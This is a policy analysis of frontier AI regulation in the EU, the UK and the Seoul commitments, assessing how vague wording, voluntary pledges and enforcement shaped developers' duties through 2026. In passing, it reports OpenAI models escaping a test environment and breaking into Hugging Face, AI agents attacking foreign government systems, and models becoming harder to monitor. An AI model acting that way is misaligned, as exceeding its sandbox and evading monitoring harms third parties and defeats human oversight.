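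EU product laws often rely on harmonised standards, which are technical rules written by European standards bodies. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the law. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act is a product safety law that relies heavily on such standards. But the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for standards on high-risk systems and published the first of these in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

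The code was meant to fill this gap until standards existed. General wording also made it easier for Parliament to reach a deal with governments that had just proposed self-regulation. *Article 56* of the EU AI Act still put some pressure on developers not to stall, because it let the Commission impose common rules if nobody had finished an adequate code by August 2, 2025. The three governments' proposal would have put no such pressure on them.

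### How the duties changed in drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Lacourt (2024) reported in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The first draft appeared on November 14, 2024, and the third in March 2025. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties took effect.

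The rules on outside testing became more detailed but also gained exceptions. The first draft, quoted by the news site The Decoder, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers. It didn't specify how much testing was sufficient. During the drafting, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample company framework based on the code. The framework had sections on independent assessors and "safely derived models", so the code's drafters were probably already considering easier treatment for models built on safe ones.

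The final rules are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part of the code that covers the most capable models. Outside evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing. Developers must give them adequate access, information, computing power and time, with at least 20 business days being appropriate for most tests. Developers may not punish evaluators who follow certain rules for publishing their findings after a release.

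A developer can skip outside testing before release if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already met the code's conditions, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the model is safe enough. This second exception is reasonable while few qualified evaluators exist, but it gives developers little reason to help more of them start. The code also no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester, though the office can use its own legal powers to evaluate a model.

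What counts as "adequate" access is also open to disagreement. The code lists things evaluators might need, such as a version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, but qualifies the list with "as appropriate". An evaluator who can use only the public version may learn that the model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether it could carry them out.

The rules on risk thresholds changed less clearly between the first draft and the final code. The first draft already required each developer to write a safety and security framework, much like the ones many companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the final code, developers must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain what makes a risk acceptable. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.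 This condition is much firmer than the Act's instruction to "assess and mitigate", because it can require a company to withdraw a product.

But each company sets its own tiers. Suppose one developer sets its limit at a model that helps beginners complete 30% of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus, and another sets it at 60%. Both limits are measurable, but the first company would have to withhold a model that scores 45% or strengthen its safeguards, while the second could sell it. The second company would have to justify its limit and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, so the office could object. Without a common limit, however, the strictness of the rule depends heavily on whether the office is willing and able to argue with each company.

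The Act required the AI Office to aim for a code with key performance indicators "as appropriate", which might have included the share of incidents reported on time. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped these indicators and said the final version was not expected to include any, explaining that the drafters had strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Without indicators, progress was harder to compare across companies, although a badly chosen indicator might have encouraged them to improve the number without improving safety. The third draft also had 16 commitments for the most capable models, while the final text had ten. This is weak evidence that the code became softer, because drafters can merge commitments or move their content into an appendix.

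Where the Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Its security rules are also much more specific than the Act's call for "adequate" protection. They include encrypting stored model weights and keeping a register of every device that holds a copy. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

It is much harder to establish who asked for these changes. The experts who led the safety chapter wrote that they had used feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, but they did not say which groups had prompted which changes. Company lobbying may have produced the exception for safer models, which helps developers that are behind the frontier. But the drafters also had their own reason to include it, since they had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would face these duties.

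### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on August 1 that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after lobbying against binding rules for models. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the full code, including these seven and Anthropic. No Chinese developer was on the list.

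Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, whereas companies that refuse to sign must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The incentives are strong, but companies can still comply with the Act without signing.

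Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it "supports AI safety" but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and thought the copyright provisions went too far. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that the safety rules were easier to accept than some other parts of the code, at least for a company that had less to gain from the copyright chapter.

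Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). The second objection is hard to settle because the Act's wording is general. A duty to test a model in line with "the state of the art" could include hiring outside evaluators, but a company could also argue that good internal testing is enough.

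Meta signed the White House's 2023 and 2026 pledges, which carried no penalties. The European code is also optional, but regulators can use it to judge whether a company has met duties backed by large fines. That difference may explain Meta's refusal to sign the European code better than the code's level of detail does, although Meta also objected to its content.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the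 AI Office's safety unit.

An incident in July had already raised doubts about reporting. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. His complaint suggests that a reporting duty without enforcement had not ensured that officials heard first, though OpenAI may still have complied with the law by filing a report after its post but within the deadline.

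Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies can be fined for false answers, but these requests are only a first step, and the Commission had not announced a fine against either company.

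The EU postponed other parts of the Act through amendments known as the digital omnibus. Parliament approved the omnibus on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

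The omnibus left the dates for the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, but it changed who decides whether a code is adequate. The AI Office used to share that decision with a board of national representatives. The Commission now decides after taking the board's opinion into account. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so national governments lost the most influence.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems without fixing what she saw as their excessive demands. The EU delayed these rules partly because the standards were missing, though there were other causes, including pressure to make European companies more competitive. It kept to its schedule for general-purpose models, for which a code was ready. Missing details can therefore delay a duty even after a legislature has passed it.

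### What the general wording gained and lost

The Act's general wording probably helped it pass. In late 2023 three large governments opposed prescriptive rules for models, and negotiators would have found it difficult to agree on a list of tests as well as on fines. The general wording also left room to learn, because drafters can revise the tests in the code without reopening the Act. The final code requires every signatory to assess risks including loss of human control and large-scale cyberattacks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described the code as tightly focused on the frontier and its enforcement as likely to become stricter gradually.

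The only number legislators fixed, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, shows the danger of being exact too early. The safety chapter's drafters designed the rules for a handful of companies but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. The European Commission now describes the threshold as under review and can adjust it without a new law.

Industry had to negotiate a second time after the law had passed. In July 2025 executives from more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, partly because the rules were still unclear. Their complaint was reasonable, since a developer that waited for the final code had about three weeks to prepare. But the largest developers had spent months in the drafting workshops and knew much of what was coming. Smaller companies with less time for meetings were more likely to be surprised.

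Civil society groups worry more about who decides whether a company has complied. According to Uuk, The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* had welcomed the code, praising its requirements for outside evaluation and public summaries of safety reports and noting that several companies had not published any safety framework.

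The general wording was a reasonable choice for the tests, which become outdated quickly, but a poor one for the level of risk at which a developer must stop. How much danger the public should bear for the benefits of a new model is partly a political question, and the legislators and drafters left it to the developers. The AI Office can challenge the developers' answers, but it has a few dozen evaluators. The office could partly address this problem without an amendment to the Act by publishing minimum risk tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks and using them to judge every company's framework.

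## The Bletchley testing promise and the UK's AI bill

Unlike the EU, the UK has no law for frontier developers and relies on them to voluntarily let a government institute test their models. The Labour Party promised binding rules before it won power in July 2024, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill and a senior minister was arguing against one. The companies' promise to allow testing and Labour's promise of binding rules both left out most of the six details.

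### What the companies agreed to

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed testing with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session, records the outcome.

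In the statement, participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the "next generation" of models for risks to national security, safety and society. It did not name any models or define which ones counted. Tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but the text did not specify what a company would hand over, how long testers would have, or what anyone had to do after a bad result. Governments only planned to share results with other countries where a model would be available, when they could do so safely.

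The statement also made each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this meant that American officials would arrange tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and might share the results with the British government. But the same text announced the UK's new AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to prepare to assess the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. The companies therefore had good reason to expect a request from the institute, even though they had not promised to grant it.

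Ministers made the outcome sound firmer. The UK government's web page *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) says the participants "have agreed to collaborate" on testing. Sunak announced that companies and governments would work together to test new models "before they are released".

### The dispute over access

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the commitments seemed to have fallen through.

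Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do. That is partly fair, since developers often change a model until shortly before release, so testers may examine a version that customers never use. But Google DeepMind had apparently managed it. Meta's Nick Clegg said companies couldn't go through a separate process in every country, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. His explanation fits the Bletchley text rather well, because the text made each government responsible for models developed in its own country.

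In a May 2024 press release carried by Wired-Gov, Greg Clark, chairman of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described an agreement that "developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee believed that refusing access broke the summit agreement. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reported that the committee also worried the institute might struggle to get access in future because it could not compel anyone to provide it.

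The published statement doesn't support the chairman's version, because it contains no promise to submit a model to anyone. The companies may have said more at the meeting, but Sunak and the committee accused them of breaking a promise without being able to quote it.

Access improved soon afterwards. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before either was released. The bad publicity may have helped, but joint testing also addressed Clegg's complaint about dealing with every country separately.

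The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it now has more than 100 technical specialists. On October 12, 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that officials had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The weeks of work suggest that access was still not assured three years after Bletchley. It depended on each developer's consent, and apparently on the US government's goodwill too. Narayan did not say how long the testers had or whether any developer had refused.

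The consequences of a bad test result are also unsettled. If the institute considers a model dangerous and its developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

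### Labour's promise gets vaguer

Labour's original promise was more detailed than its manifesto. On the day of the Bletchley session, the party said it would force companies to report before training models above a capability threshold and to run safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, promised a statutory code that would make companies share their test data. He also said Labour would put the institute on "a statutory footing", the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in July.

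The June 2024 manifesto included none of this. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The law firm Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that nobody had confirmed which companies these were.

The promise softened again in the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans. The government would now "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Another law firm's analysis, Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, found no details of those requirements in the speech or its background notes.

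| Detail | Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Labour's promise, November 2023 | Labour's manifesto, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Named companies and governments (1) | Companies developing powerful AI (½) | A "handful of companies", not named (½) |
| What they must do | Collaborate on tests, with no terms of access (½) | Report before training and run tests, with no content given (½) | "Binding regulation", no duty (0) |
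| Above what threshold | The "next generation", but no measure (½) | Capability, but no level (½) | "Most powerful", but no measure (½) |
| Who checks | Governments, with no stated powers (½) | "Independent oversight", not named (½) | Missing (0) |
| What follows a breach | Missing (0) | Missing (0) | Missing (0) |
| By what date | Missing (0) | "Urgently" (0) | Missing (0) |
| Total out of 6 | 2½ | 2 | 1 |

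The King's Speech would also score 1. Labour could have repeated its existing reporting duty in one line of its manifesto, though manifestos are short and a party can reasonably leave the details to a later document. As with Altman's answers to the Senate, the earlier, more detailed version stayed on the record, but nobody had to explain why the details had been dropped.

### Why the bill did not appear in 2024 or 2025

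In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation within the next year would make the existing voluntary agreements binding. In February 2025 a Labour source told The Guardian that the bill was "properly in the background". The newspaper attributed the delay to ministers wanting to align with the new Trump administration, which disliked European-style regulation. In June 2025 The Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted one comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright.

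Kyle's second decision, to combine the safety law with copyright, probably did the most damage. The safety law would have been fairly narrow, covering only a handful of developers, but it now had to wait until ministers settled the harder question of copyright. AI companies were at odds with musicians, publishers and film-makers over that question, and ministers had already spent months failing to satisfy either side.

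Neither reason had much to do with missing details. Ministers could have drafted a reporting duty in 2024 from Labour's 2023 promise. The government hadn't published a draft. A published one might have been harder to shelve, because MPs could have asked what was wrong with it.

Some of the pressure in these years came from people who wanted the promise kept but didn't ask what was in it. By December 2025 the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The campaign kept the pledge in the news, but its call was worded about as generally as the manifesto, so a minister could agree with it and still not know what to put in a bill.

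In July 2025, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The word "most" leaves room for a separate law on the few most powerful models, but the reply was still much weaker than Kyle's plain promise of a statutory footing a year earlier.

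In the House of Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced a bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025 that would create an AI authority and require businesses to appoint AI officers. Bills from individual peers seldom become law without government support, and this one dealt with AI in business generally, so it would not have delivered Labour's pledge. In a debate on June 4, 2026, a peer again urged the government to put its AI principles into statute (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

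### Questions and answers in autumn 2026

By September 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister, and AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked government systems abroad. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's pledge had rested on capabilities that were hypothetical in 2024 but now existed.

Parliamentary committees began asking more pointed questions. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was "considering additional statutory requirements". Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026)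 complained that the law did not target the companies that create AI systems, and called for immediate action.

Liam Byrne, chairman of the business committee, wrote to Narayan on September 16 about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan did not provide a draft bill, set a date for one or refuse to produce one. Onwurah's question about statutory requirements invited the same kind of answer, because a minister can truthfully claim to be considering almost anything. It would have been harder to deflect the question "Will you publish a draft by March, and if not, why not?"

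Narayan was more forthcoming at Labour's conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who said Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on licensed material, and one that copies without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit from the owners. A bigger weakness in Narayan's argument is that nearly all the models Britons use come from abroad, and a ban on training in Britain would not affect them.

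In his October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put more weight on expertise. He recalled that early laws against child labour in factories had achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833. The comparison is good, but it also counts against relying on a voluntary institute, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill without the invitation that the AI Security Institute needs.

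### The clause in the cyber security bill

The closest thing to a legal duty came a week later in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber risks, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

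According to an opinion article by Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. It could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model. The clause is much more definite than the manifesto about who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. But it leaves the duties largely to later regulations, and because it reaches developers only through their customers, it might miss a dangerous model that no essential service had adopted.

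Smith objected that ministers had introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament very little time to examine them. That is a fair complaint even for someone who wants the powers, because if the details arrive in secondary legislation, MPs can usually only accept or reject them, not change them.

Judging by the order of events, the committees deserve only a little credit for the clause. Narayan announced on October 12 that he was considering changes to the bill, including the reporting of near misses. Byrne's committee first questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the next day, so that hearing can't have prompted the announcement. The September letters came early enough to have influenced it, and Onwurah had asked specifically about reporting. But the attacks also came early enough, and they would have worried ministers even without the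 letters.

Byrne's committee was far more specific in its November report. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing, require incident reports or halt a release, and made recommendations on each. Twelve days later Burnham announced four "guardrails" for an international agreement. He wants to call it the Manchester Compact and negotiate it while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the guardrails as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI but didn't announce a domestic bill for frontier developers.

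The guardrails and the committee's report both cover incident reporting and outside checks, but the guardrails leave out liability, whistleblowers and any legal power to stop a release. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) records asking Burnham whether the companies would go along with the guardrails. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him "intervention is needed". This is another vague endorsement, made in private and passed on by a prime minister, and it doesn't tell MPs which intervention the companies would accept.

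### The refusal in December

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported on December 2 that the government would seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest answer so far when he told the BBC that a law could leave Britain without access to the most advanced models and that no country could pass one alone. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm.

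Losing access to the best models would hurt the UK more in 2026 than when Labour made its pledge. By then, government experts had used frontier AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Without the best models, the UK would be badly placed to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks. Reynolds's other reason, that the leading developers are foreign, is weaker because this was equally true in 2024, when Labour promised to regulate them.

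Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has the AI Act and strict rules on data and competition, yet its figure is only four percentage points higher than the UK's, so regulation doesn't seem to have cut it off from new models. The UK is a smaller market than the EU, though, so a company would lose less by leaving it, and the figures cover ordinary releases rather than early access for government testers.

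The more serious worry is losing early access. According to Constantin, officials fear that creating a new regulator could cause the institute to lose the early access it now has to American models. If so, the voluntary arrangement gives the companies leverage over the government, because they can withdraw access if Parliament tries to make it mandatory. Voluntary testing would then make a law riskier to propose, even if no company has made a threat, as well as reducing what the law would add, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model.

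But the argument about access that Reynolds used to reject a law in general applies to some duties more than others. A duty to report serious incidents would not delay a release or require a developer to hand over a model. Companies that signed the EU's code already have to file such reports, so sending the UK government a copy would take them little extra work. Byrne maintains that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

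Reynolds's refusal is more useful to MPs than Narayan's "full range of potential interventions" because it came with a reason they can check. Byrne's committee could ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in writing whether they would withhold models from Britain, or from the institute, if the law required incident reports. It could also ask whether their answer would change if the law required testing before release.

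## The Seoul safety commitments

Six months after Bletchley, the UK and South Korea hosted a second AI summit, mostly online. On its first day, May 21, 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At Bletchley, companies had agreed only to cooperate on testing. This time, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, and anyone could check whether it had. But each company would decide for itself how much risk was too much.

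### What the companies signed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the second, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them and gives examples. Under the fourth, it describes what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below the threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise.

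The word "deemed" leaves open who decides. Companies were supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company had to approve the thresholds. Governments could have closed this gap by agreeing on shared thresholds. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that 27 countries and the EU set out to develop them before the next summit, in Paris. They did not agree on any there, so each company's own thresholds remained the only ones it had promised to respect. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made new pledges, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

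| Detail | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Named companies (1) |
| What they must do | Publish a framework with listed contents, and follow it (1) |
| Above what threshold | Models that match or exceed "the most advanced models", but no measure (½) |
| Who checks | Missing; companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" (0) |
| What follows a breach | Missing (0) |
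| By what date | The summit in France, February 2025 (1) |
| Total out of 6 | 3½ |

The total is higher than for the White House pledges of 2023 or the accord of 2026, but parts of the text are still too vague to check. Under the fifth paragraph, companies should "continually invest" in their ability to keep the first four. The seventh lets a company withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company decides whether it would. A list of "current best practices" repeats the White House's eight commitments of 2023 almost item by item, including the promise to "work toward" sharing information.

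Near the end, the Seoul commitments include a sentence that is unusually strict for a voluntary pledge: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company that took this seriously could not define its thresholds only as "unacceptable harm."

### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit met. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published a month after the deadline, counted 12 frameworks. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, and the other two came from Nvidia and the AI developer Magic. Both companies had joined the commitments three days before the Paris summit, along with the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

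The number then stopped growing, and METR still counted 12 in December 2025. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework at Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

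The timing of the companies' first frameworks is fairly good evidence that the deadline mattered. Nine companies published one between the Seoul summit and March 2025, and none did in the following nine months. Meta published its first in the week before the Paris summit. Some of the nine might have published anyway, because the EU was already drafting its code of practice. But the EU's rules became more pressing during 2025, so if they were the reason, more companies should have published first frameworks later that year.

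The commitments also carried no penalty, so a signatory that had published nothing by the end of February 2025 stayed on the list and had little reason to hurry.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It checked whether each of the first 16 signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and graded the quality of their policies. Ten companies fell short, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. By METR's count, ten of the 16 had published a framework, but only six passed this test, so about four seem to have published one that left out part of what they had promised. The grades reflect one small group's opinion, but others can more easily check the count of companies that fell short.

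### What the frameworks contain

METR's December edition records which elements appear in each of the 12 frameworks. The table sets its counts beside the promises they correspond to.

| Promise in the Seoul text | Could an outsider check it? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes | 10 of the first 16 had published by March 2025 |
| Set thresholds for severe risks | Yes for whether they exist, no for whether they are low enough | 9 of 12 frameworks have capability thresholds |
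| Don't deploy a model if its risks stay too high | Only if the threshold is measurable | 9 of 12 give conditions for halting deployment |
| Don't develop such a model | Only if the threshold is measurable and outsiders know about the model | 8 of 12 give conditions for halting development |
| Assign responsibility for keeping the promises | Partly | All 12 describe some form of accountability |
| "Continually invest" in better methods | No | Nobody can count this |

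Every company that published a framework named a committee or an officer, but a third left out any condition for halting development, although the commitments explicitly called for one. Cohere's framework had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. These counts show only whether a framework mentions an item, so a threshold that no model could reach would count as much as a strict one.

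*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the content of the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and the paper gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

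The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. Nuclear engineers have had decades to learn how reactors fail, while AI developers are writing rules for abilities their models may not have yet. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Scientific uncertainty could explain that, but it can't explain the low scores on governance, which covers who decides, who audits and who can object. A company can let an auditor read its files without knowing how dangerous its next model will be. Combining the best practices in the group would have earned 75% on governance, but the median company scored 20%, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal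 audit.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in 2026. On safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework but received a D−, largely because the panel took account of Chinese regulation. The ranking broadly matches that of Stelling and colleagues, but both exercises graded frameworks under the same four headings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different ones.

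### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a report on its safety tests. On April 3 a Google executive said that the release was "experimental", that the company had already run the tests, and that a report would follow when the model was ready for full production. But days earlier, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with detailed evaluations, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. TIME reported this chronology.

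Fortune (2025) wrote in April that Google had gone back on its promises. In August, 63 British parliamentarians, including MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" because it had published no evaluation when it released the model, had published very little afterwards, and had refused to say whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

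Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by the institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It also gave TIME the names of three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said the institute had received the model only after the release. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had been the only company reported to have given the institute early access.

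Whether Google broke its word depends on which clause one reads:

- **Reporting capabilities.** The Seoul text asks companies to "publicly report" what their models can do but gives no date. Google published a report, so it kept the letter of this promise.
- **Testing before release.** Companies must assess risks before deploying a model and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had run tests in time, and outsiders could not check. "As appropriate" probably excuses the late access for the institute.
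- **Explaining who was involved.** The eighth paragraph asks companies to explain how, "if at all", governments and others take part in assessing risks. Google's April document mentioned outside testers without naming them, and the company did not answer a question about the institute until August. This is the parliamentarians' best point, although the paragraph has no deadline either.

Google therefore has some justification for saying it kept its commitments, but the parliamentarians are equally justified in saying it defeated the purpose of those commitments. People mainly need a safety report when they are deciding whether to use a model or worry about it, which is hard to do when the report arrives a month late.

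The letter asked Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public can use a model, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name the testers of each model and the dates of their work. All three requests would have filled gaps in the 2024 text, and a government negotiator could have raised them in a few lines before the summit. By August 2025 Google had less reason to agree, because a clear definition would have amounted to admitting a breach. The letter led Google to name testers in a statement to reporters, but the statement answered neither of the first two requests and set no new rule.

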